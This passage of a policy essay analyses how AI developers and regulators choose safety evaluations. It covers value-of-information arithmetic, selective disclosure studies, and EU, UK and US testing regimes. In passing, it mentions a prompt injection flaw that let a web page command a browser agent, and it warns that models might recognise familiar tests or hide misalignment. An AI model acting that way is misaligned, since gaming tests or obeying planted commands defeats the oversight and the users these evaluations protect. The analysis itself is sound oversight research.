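The company prefers B, but society gains more from A. If A costs 1, the company won't run it even when it is the only test available, although society would gain a net 12.9. The company also wouldn't add A after a clean result from B, because a flag from A would then raise the chance of danger only to 23 per cent. At that probability, the company's expected loss is 6.9, still less than the cost of stronger protections.

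Both tests are worth more to society here than when the overseer bore the whole loss, because they also correct a bad plan. Society would do slightly better if the company skipped Test B and applied stronger protections, with a loss of 10 instead of 11. How much this matters depends on the company's share of the harm.

| Harm the company bears, out of 100 | Plan without a test | Value of A to company / society | Value of B to company / society |
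|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Standard protections | 0 / 0 | 1 / 9 |
| 30 | Standard protections | 0.6 / 13.9 | 2 / 9 |
| 60 | Stronger protections | 4.3 / 3.9 | 3 / −1 |
| 100 | Stronger protections | 3.9 / 3.9 | 0 / 0 |

At a share of 20, the company would release the model with standard protections even if Test A flagged it, so A is worthless to everyone. At 60, Test B does harm because the company would otherwise use stronger protections but relaxes them after a clean result. This saves the company money and leaves society worse off by 1. An outsider who saw the company run this extra safety test would probably think well of the company.

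Nobody has measured what share of the harm an AI company would bear if it caused an accident. The share could be large for moderate accidents, since the company might lose customers, staff and the right to operate. But a company can't lose more than it has. One worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth, so the incentive to test is probably weakest for the worst dangers.

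Test results can also help people who didn't pay for them. If a laboratory trial costs 2 and would be worth 1 to each of four companies, no single company will pay for it, even though it would be worth 4 to the group. This may be another reason why outside researchers, rather than the companies, ran the large public trial of novices in the laboratory.

### What developers report about social harms

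A company that chose tests this way would test most carefully for risks that affect its own sales or legal position. The most thorough evidence on this concerns social harms such as bias and pollution. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained a developer's results for both its own model and other developers' models.

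The researchers scored the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

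Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so they included a study of bias because it evaluated bias. They included a developer's report because the developer had released a model, and gave it a zero for every subject it didn't mention. The comparison shows that the outside studies were detailed, but it doesn't show that outsiders had covered every model.

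The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the data, and Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Bias scores also fluctuated, rising from 0.32 in one quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the next, and some quarters include only a few models. Still, developers had published environmental figures before, so a lack of know-how can't explain why they stopped.

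In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One, at a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias was not a priority in the political climate of the time and that the company played it down. Another said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

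Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention. One interviewee explained that companies worry about their reputations and already treat toxic output as a business risk. Another gave the more innocent explanation that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most of the other subjects. Both could be true, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

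Some gaps have little to do with self-interest. Only about 8 per cent of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and interviewees described a lack of good methods as well as attention. Non-profit and industry developers both averaged 0.56 in their reports at release, while governments averaged 0.36. If the profit motive were the main cause, non-profits should have done better than industry, although one interviewee suggested that non-profits evaluate less because they have less money.

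The study covers only social impacts, and the researchers deliberately left out joint evaluations on subjects such as biological weapons. It also measures only what developers report, so a zero means that a developer published nothing about a subject, though it may have run a test and kept the result private. The remark about product adoption does concern which evaluations a company runs, but it comes from one person in a small sample.

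### Disclosure about safety tests

There is also little public information about more dangerous kinds of failure. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight safety details about each agent and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Nine developers published capability benchmark scores for their agents, often without any safety results.

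Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level safety principles but disclose the evidence selectively. The numbers only partly support that description. Nine of 30 agents is also a small share, so most developers published little about capabilities or safety. Eighteen of the 30 agents had some programme for outsiders to report security flaws, which a company mainly interested in appearances might not want.

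Many of these products run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their makers may rely on tests that the model's developer ran. That saves money, but those tests don't cover the risks from the tools and permissions the product adds. For Perplexity's Comet, an agent that controls a web browser, Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of the agent itself, although the company had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet, including one that let a malicious web page give it commands.

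Company safety frameworks show what developers are willing to promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

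The standard is demanding for such a young industry, a written promise may differ from what a company does, and some companies have revised their frameworks since. But the scores still help to separate what companies can't yet do from what they choose not to promise. A company that copied its best rivals would score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, perhaps because the methods hardly exist, but 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that many AI companies haven't adopted practices that were available.

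All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion because none promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Readers therefore can't be sure of hearing about a bad result, though the scores aren't evidence that any company has suppressed a report.

Companies also have a large say in which outside tests happen. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish with new models. It reports that 68 per cent were internal and that some outside evaluators got funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator with a week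 and no access to the model's internals can run only certain tests, so the company shapes the choice even without naming a test.

When outsiders find a problem, a company may not respond in public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk, the company had not documented a specific and proportionate response and linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a flaw quietly would count as not responding, so the true share of findings without a response is probably lower.

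### Choosing a test to persuade somebody

Companies use tests both to learn about their models and to persuade customers, investors and officials. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how much a person can gain by choosing the test, even if they must report its result honestly to someone who reasons perfectly.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both start out believing the chance of guilt is 30 per cent. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It points to guilt 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of the time. Half of those defendants are guilty,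 which is just enough for the judge to convict. She knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation, and she still convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew who was guilty.

The same calculation works for a safety test. Suppose a company needs approval from officials who bear the full costs in the original example, and who therefore allow standard protections only if the chance of danger is 10 per cent or less. Without a test they refuse, because the prior chance of danger is 20 per cent. They would approve the model 80 per cent of the time with a perfect test, but only 49 per cent of the time with Test A.

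The company can do better with a test that never flags a safe model and catches five in nine dangerous ones. Safe models contribute 0.80 to the chance of a clean result, and the four in nine dangerous models that the test misses contribute 0.20 × 4/9 = 0.089. After a clean result the chance of danger is 0.089 / 0.889, or exactly 10 per cent, so the officials approve the model. This happens 89 per cent of the time. Their average loss is 0.111 × 10 + 0.089 × 100 = 10, the same as if they had refused every model without a test. The company's ideal test is a slightly more sensitive version of Test B, at the point where any further sensitivity would make it useful to the officials.

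Suspecting the company's motives doesn't help the officials much, because they already know how sensitive the test is and have drawn the right conclusion from it. They can, however, demand stronger evidence. The next table shows which test the company would choose if the officials committed in advance to a stricter standard.

| Highest chance of danger officials accept | Sensitivity of the company's test | Models approved | Dangerous models approved | Officials' average cost |
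|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 89% | 44% | 10 |
| 5% | 79% | 84% | 21% | 5.8 |
| 1% | 96% | 81% | 4% | 2.7 |

Officials would find this standard hard to keep to. If the company submits a clean result from a weaker test, leaving a 7 per cent chance of danger, the officials' expected loss would be 7 from approving and 10 from refusing. They would be tempted to approve, and a company that expects them to do so has no reason to run the better test.

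Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that a sender can't gain from persuasion if the receiver would already do what the sender wants. At a prior of 0.05, the officials would approve the model without any test. The company could only lose by running one, even though Test B would be worth 2.25 to the officials. People who are content to approve a model by default should therefore expect companies to volunteer little evidence about it.

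The theory assumes that the company can't hide a result, but in practice it often can, and a sceptical reader then has to interpret silence. Suppose a company publishes Test A's results only when they are clean. A reader who knows that the company ran the test can treat silence as a flag and raise the chance of danger from 20 to 37 per cent. If the reader thinks the company is equally likely to have run the test or not, silence raises the chance only to 26 per cent. So a company benefits when readers don't know which tests it has run, and for most developers in the disclosure studies, readers don't know.

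No published evidence shows an AI company working out the most persuasive test in this way. Short red-teaming exercises resemble Test B, but companies have reason enough to run them because they are quick and often useful.

### Legal exposure

A test result can become evidence against the company that ordered it. If the company releases a model after a flag and somebody is harmed, a lawyer can show that the company had a warning. Suppose each flag costs the company 2 on average in future legal trouble. Test A flags 51 per cent of models, so its expected legal cost is 1.02, more than the 0.6 that the test was worth to the company. Test B flags only 10 per cent and would still be worth 1.8. Companies that fear a paper trail therefore have most reason to avoid sensitive tests with many false alarms, such as A, because even a mistaken flag leaves a record and about 63 per cent of A's flags are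 mistaken.

The interviews partly support this. Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers report least where bad findings could damage their reputation or bring trouble with regulators. But interviewees also gave compliance and reducing risk as reasons to run evaluations. A company that wants to know about a danger but not disclose it may run the test and keep the result private.

Liability for the harm itself has the opposite effect. If the company in the example had to pay 60 of the 100 instead of 30, Test A's value to it would rise from 0.6 to 4.3, making A worth more to it than B. Making a company pay for harm gives it a reason to look for danger, but making it pay extra for having known about the danger discourages it from looking, unless a court would also punish it for failing to run an obvious test.

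Penalties for broken promises can also discourage companies from committing to specific tests. California's SB-53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A company that says only that it "may consider" a test can hardly violate its framework by skipping it. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such language, though there are other reasons for it, such as how quickly tests go out of date.

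### Racing other companies

Competition increases what a company loses from each week that testing delays it. In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that both faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years. To profit from that spending, the leading developers have to stay ahead of each other and of cheaper models that anyone can download.

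In the worked example, a small increase in this pressure changes the choice of test. If rivals would take customers during the delay, stronger protections might cost the company 12 instead of 10. Society doesn't lose the extra 2 if those customers move to a rival with an equally good product. After a flag from Test A, the company's expected loss under standard protections is 11.2, so it would no longer act on the flag, and A becomes worthless to it. Test B keeps most of its value, at 1.8, because its flags are certain. A company under pressure will therefore tend to start by dropping the tests that give early, uncertain warnings.

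Rivals also affect how much harm a company thinks it would add by releasing a model. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how far a model would increase risk relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. This can be reasonable. If an equally dangerous model is already available and would cause 80 of the 100 units of harm, another release adds only 20, and even a company that counted all 20 would ignore a flag from Test A. But two companies can each use the other's model to justify releasing their own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk this way could let standards weaken across the industry.

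Researchers also compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, and in August it dropped that commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one of its thresholds for automated AI research partly by an example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Its next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which makes it easier to argue that a result falls short of the threshold. Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were learning from experience or giving themselves more leeway. Anthropic also removed a promise to pause unilaterally, but it published a long explanation.

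The pattern seems to have continued. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The institute campaigns on risks from advanced technology, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the changes to the published frameworks.

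Racing doesn't explain everything the companies have done. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, although both had rivals close behind them. Perhaps they expected to bear a large share of the harm from an accident, or perhaps their leaders cared about the harm to others. Either would make the companies' interests closer to society's than a share of 30 implies.

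### Reputation and staff

Some pressures lead companies to test more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) publicly grades nine developers. In July it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, while four of the other six got an F. The institute ranked OpenAI first in that category for its broader evaluation suite and variety of outside testers. Companies that compete for researchers and officials' trust have a reason to care about such grades.

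However, public grades depend on what graders can see, so a broad suite looks better than a narrow one even if half its tests duplicate the others. Concern for its reputation can also lead a company to run a test without acting on the result. A company that bears 20 of the 100 in the example might run Test A to please its critics, but it would release the model with standard protections whatever the result, unless ignoring a flag would cause a scandal.

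Employees are harder to satisfy with appearances, because they can often see both the result and what the company does with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that AI companies have "conflicted feelings" and keep discussing internally whether to stop. *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that other former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said their companies don't take safety seriously enough. People who leave in protest are not typical of those who stay, but experienced researchers are scarce, and a company that would lose a few of them by skipping a test has a financial reason to run it. In the example, if Test A were the only test available, keeping staff goodwill worth 0.5 would be enough to justify its price of 1.

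Staff can apply this pressure only if they can object safely. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, 90 per cent for letting employees report breaches of their frameworks anonymously, and gave Microsoft and xAI 75 per cent for similar protections. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it had a whistleblowing policy but its framework did not promise protection from retaliation. Most of the remaining companies scored 10 per cent or less.

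The leading companies may also want someone to require them all to test their models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. This could suit the companies even if they cared only about profit, because a company that runs a slow test falls less far behind if its rivals have to run it too. The companies would also have some influence over which tests the body chose.

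## How regulators and government institutes choose tests

A public body loses no customers when a test delays a release, so it should be freer than a company to choose the tests that best serve society. But it usually has less money than the company and less time with the model, and it may look only for the dangers that a law or a minister allows. The European Union leaves most of the choice of tests to companies, the United Kingdom has given it to a specialist institute, and the United States has given an important part of it to an intelligence agency.

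### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how a company can comply. A company that signs it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. The code mentions kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift trials, but it doesn't set pass marks or name individual tests, so each company chooses which tests to run. Signatories must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

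Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a fallback. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, and the office regards technical discussions with them as "a first tool of choice". Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may also hold a structured dialogue with a company before requesting access to a model it wants to evaluate.

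If an evaluation goes ahead, the European Commission picks the tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does not list them, but lets officials request whatever access suits the evaluation's purpose. That can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging of what they do. This protects the test, because a company that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them well.

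The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and check at least the past 12 months for contracts between the two. The company can object to an expert but has no veto. This is stricter than the usual arrangement, in which a developer invites an evaluator and sometimes funds it.

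Because discussion comes before testing, officials will probably test mostly the models they still have doubts about. A clean result will then be less reassuring, as in the earlier hospital ward example, so they will need very sensitive tests.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is an unusually full account of how a government body selects tests. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute took its present name, so the priorities may have changed. The institute focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, which it identified roughly by the computing power used to train them. It recognised that this approach could miss other dangerous systems.

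It tested for four things: help with misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. It said it chose these because they had the greatest potential for harm, government had special expertise in some of them, and the work would not duplicate what others were doing. Avoiding duplication fits the earlier analysis of evaluation suites. Potential harm is a cruder guide, because even a test for an enormous danger may be unable to change any decision.

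To meet tight deadlines, the institute was piloting three tiers of testing.

| Tier | Methods | When the institute uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests across many areas | As a first look | A few days; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | Manual work to draw out ability, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant improvement on earlier models | One to two weeks |
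| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift trial | After a large jump in ability or a worrying Tier 2 result | Several weeks |

The tiers save specialists' time, but a dangerous model reaches the last one only if both earlier tiers detect it. If Tier 1 detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and Tier 2 detects 90 per cent of those, only 72 per cent get the most thorough examination. The institute accepted that Tier 1 has low accuracy, and said it is an open scientific question how far one tier's results can substitute for the next's. A model also moves to Tier 2 based on how much it improves on earlier models, not on how dangerous it is. A model that is only slightly better than its predecessor could therefore cross a danger threshold without triggering Tier 2.

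Two other practices bring the institute closer to the ideal. It designs, reviews and approves its tests, along with a draft of the report, before it gets the model, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results. It also tries to cover every route to a given harm, because it found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area was weak evidence about the others. Its longer-term aim was to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold.

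The institute did not think the science was mature enough to certify any model as safe. Its results can therefore change a decision only if a company or minister acts on them.

### The United States

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the unclassified tests. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with foreign ones and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in models from adversaries. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions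 with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second, classified process. Officials must develop a secret benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing.

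Much of this process is hidden. The threshold is classified, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August. The framework for sharing models is unclassified, but the White House still withheld it, and an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". People briefed on the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. In August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quoted an NSA official who wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. In September the administration reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for records,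 but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

CAISI has also become less open. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its reviews while they implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was not quite complete, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after that story. US senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued in *CAISI Letter* that open findings help other researchers, and he valued CAISI's public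 comparisons of Chinese and American models.

### How the constraints affect selection

The words "demonstrable risks" steer CAISI towards dangers that somebody has already demonstrated convincingly. Misalignment is a poor fit because the models that matter most might hide it. Both the EU code and the British institute's priorities leave more room for tests of whether people could lose control of a system. The American order is narrower still because its benchmark measures cyber ability. A model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify for the 30-day review, though the definition Axios's sources described may be broader. The order also leaves out open models, for which testing before release is especially useful. A company can add protections to its own service after a bad result, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

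A narrow mandate has some advantages. An agency that concentrates on a few dangers has the resources for tests good enough to change a decision, and one with access to intelligence may know which attacks hostile groups are planning.

A classified benchmark should keep its sensitivity for longer than a public one, because a company can't train a model to pass questions it has never seen. But outsiders can't look for mistakes in the test, and other evaluators can't tell whether they are duplicating it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to validate either. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities, and they don't take money from AI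 developers. Their assessment would use up some of the 30 days, but they could avoid this by checking the benchmark itself beforehand.

Thirty days is enough for the British institute's first two tiers and perhaps a short version of the third, but not for a laboratory trial lasting months. The timing of access also matters. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. The British institute, by contrast, was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one.

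Under the original assumptions of the worked example, with a prior of 0.20, Test A is worth 3.9. If evaluators must wait for the final model and finish before the decision only half the time, the test's average value falls to 1.95. If they test a proxy model instead, they may always finish in time, but the test's sensitivity might fall from 0.95 to 0.85 because the two models differ. The test would then be worth 2.1, slightly more than if they waited. Waiting would be better if the models differed a lot, and the British institute had not settled how to define similarity.

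AI overseers in both the US and the EU are short of staff and money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If it spent all of that on 40 evaluations, each would get $250,000. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and two former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In Brussels, the Commission can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research organisation Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at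 least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Small teams will tend to choose automated tests and rely on what the company has already done, and they may lack the staff to replace those tests once they saturate.

Dependence on companies can lower the quality of the tests. The AI Security Institute wanted a version of each model without its usual refusals, the ability to turn safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. Without these, a test of what a model can do may only measure how often it refuses. Suppose using the ordinary version cut Test A's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.70. At a prior of 0.20 the test would be worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave an 11 per cent chance of danger. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to choose a test that would embarrass them, though none of these bodies has reported doing so.

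American companies may have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, removing them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a critic of the administration, and Conner wrote both this analysis and the October list of open questions, so the two are not independent. Even so, these events would give any developer a reason to cooperate. This pressure makes better tests possible and gives their results more influence over a release, but there is no published rule for which results would lead officials to hold a model back.

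### Blame

Officials often expect more blame for missing a danger than for a delay that proves needless, because a disaster's victims are easy to identify and few people notice the benefits a delay postponed. To see how this affects the choice of test, suppose that society's losses are those in the worked example, but that the official feels only 1 of the 10 units lost to stronger protections. The official still feels all 100 units of harm from a dangerous model released with standard protections, and so wants stronger protections whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 per cent.

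| | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Test A to society | 0.48 | 3.90 |
| Value of Test A to the official | 0.32 | 0 |
| Value of Test B to society | 2.25 | 0 |
| Value of Test B to the official | 0 | 0 |

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 0.05, society would gain most from Test B, which misses half the dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. The official prefers Test A because a model that passes B still has a 2.6 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is too high for someone who would take the blame. A company that bears little of the harm errs in the opposite direction and prefers B. At a prior of 0.20, the official sees no use for either test, and would want a test with A's false-alarm rate only if it missed fewer than about one in 40 dangerous models.

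An institute that only gives advice probably feels this pressure less than a regulator that approves products. It can also reduce its risk of blame by not testing for a danger, since nobody can then accuse it of clearing the model. Politics can reverse the pressure. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it could expect complaints about delay.

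Harsh blame for missing a danger is sometimes justified, because a missed catastrophe can be far worse than a late product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder. As tests become less likely to detect dangers, even an official who weighed both mistakes correctly would relax protections less often.

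### Regulators that calculate the value of tests

Regulators use long-term animal studies to decide whether a chemical causes cancer. In 1988, *Information Value of the Rodent Bioassay*, by Lester Lave and colleagues, weighed the price of a study against the mistakes it would prevent. It concluded that the studies had not been worth their cost for almost all the chemicals tested until then.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen. Suppose one in ten chemicals of some kind causes cancer. Leaving such a chemical unrestricted costs society $10 million, and restricting a harmless one costs $1 million. Without a test, the expected cost is $1 million if the regulator leaves a chemical alone and $900,000 if it restricts it, so the regulator restricts the chemical. It could instead first run a quick laboratory test or a two-year animal study.

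| | Quick test | Animal study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of carcinogens flagged | 70% | 85% |
| Share of harmless chemicals flagged | 30% | 25% |
| Expected cost of mistakes | $570,000 | $375,000 |
| Value of the test | $330,000 | $525,000 |
| Price | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Value minus price | $280,000 | −$1,475,000 |

The regulator should choose the quick test, although the animal study gives fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Even perfect information would be worth only $900,000 here, so no study costing $2 million could pay for itself. The animal study would become the better choice if so many people handled the chemical that both mistakes were more than ten times as costly.

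The US Environmental Protection Agency has since included time in such calculations. In a case study published in 2024, it compared the conventional process, which takes years, with a faster one based on a five-day animal study of gene activity. The faster process leaves more uncertainty about the safe dose, but it was the better choice in most scenarios, largely because people remain exposed to a harmful chemical while regulators wait for a better answer. AI overseers face a similar choice whenever a slow trial would produce results only after a model is in use.

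British health technology assessment has gone furthest in making the losses from wrong decisions comparable. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, compares a treatment's cost with the quality-adjusted years of life it adds, and has long published the range it is normally willing to pay for one such year. Analysts can therefore express the loss from a wrong decision in pounds, multiply the loss per patient by the number of patients, and see whether a new trial would be worth paying for. In the early 2000s, Karl Claxton and colleagues piloted this method for the health service's research programme to help decide which studies to fund. The institute can also recommend a treatment only for use in research, which suits cases where the evidence is weak and more of it could change the decision.

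An AI regulator has some of the inputs to such a calculation. It can find out how much a test costs and how long it takes, and companies could tell it roughly what stronger protections cost them. But it has no counterpart to the one-in-ten figure, and no measured error rates. Toxicologists can at least check an animal study against the small number of chemicals known to cause cancer in people. And no government has published a figure for the loss from an AI catastrophe that officials could weigh against the cost of delay, the way British officials use a published value for a year of healthy life.

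None of the EU, British or American documents on AI testing described here contains a value-of-information calculation. The British tiers and the EU's preference for discussion come closest, because both reserve the more resource-intensive work for cases where less intensive steps have left a doubt.

### Who should develop the tests

Regulators can only choose tests that someone has built. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four arrangements: governments can build tests themselves, work with contractors, fund third parties through grants, or leave the job to AI companies. The paper proposes nine criteria and a two-step process for identifying first who is capable of developing a given test and then who is suitable. Capability and suitability can conflict. An AI company may know best how to draw out its model's abilities, but it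 has an interest in the result. A government may be the only body with the classified information needed to test for weapons knowledge, but it may not have enough people who can write the software.

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem through a partnership with the US government's CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark as a way to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models in chemistry. CAISI gets a test that it might not have had the staff to build. But Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The European Commission must consider ownership ties of this kind before it appoints an expert to evaluate a model. Meta's stake doesn't show that anything is wrong with DualChem, and a published benchmark is easier to check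 than a secret one.

### Fixed lists and discretion

A regulator can require the same tests of everyone or decide case by case. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, mostly uses fixed lists. The more tonnes of a substance a company makes or imports each year, the more test results it must supply, and it can omit one only for recognised reasons. Tonnage is a crude measure of the stakes, but using it means the most expensive tests are generally required for the substances where a mistake could affect the most people.

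For AI, a fixed list would make results comparable between companies and over time. It would also be easy to enforce, because regulators would only have to check whether a company ran each test. Under the EU code, by contrast, officials who think a company has tested too little have to argue that its methods were not rigorous enough. A list would also limit self-serving choices, since a company could not replace a sensitive test with one that rarely raises an alarm.

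The great weakness of a required list of tests is that companies can prepare for it. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut emissions during it. An AI model may learn to recognise a familiar test even if nobody intends it to. Lists also become outdated quickly. A law that named the main biological benchmarks of 2024 would have obliged companies to keep running them after they saturated.

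Discretion avoids both problems if the officials are good and have time. They can drop a saturated test, follow up a strange result, and choose tests based on what they already believe about the particular model, as decision analysis recommends. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials changed a test to suit the model or because a minister or a company asked them to. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could use its secret process to favour one developer over another, and being free to choose a different test for each company would make that easier. Discretion also requires more from staff, so it is risky for an office that is already too small.

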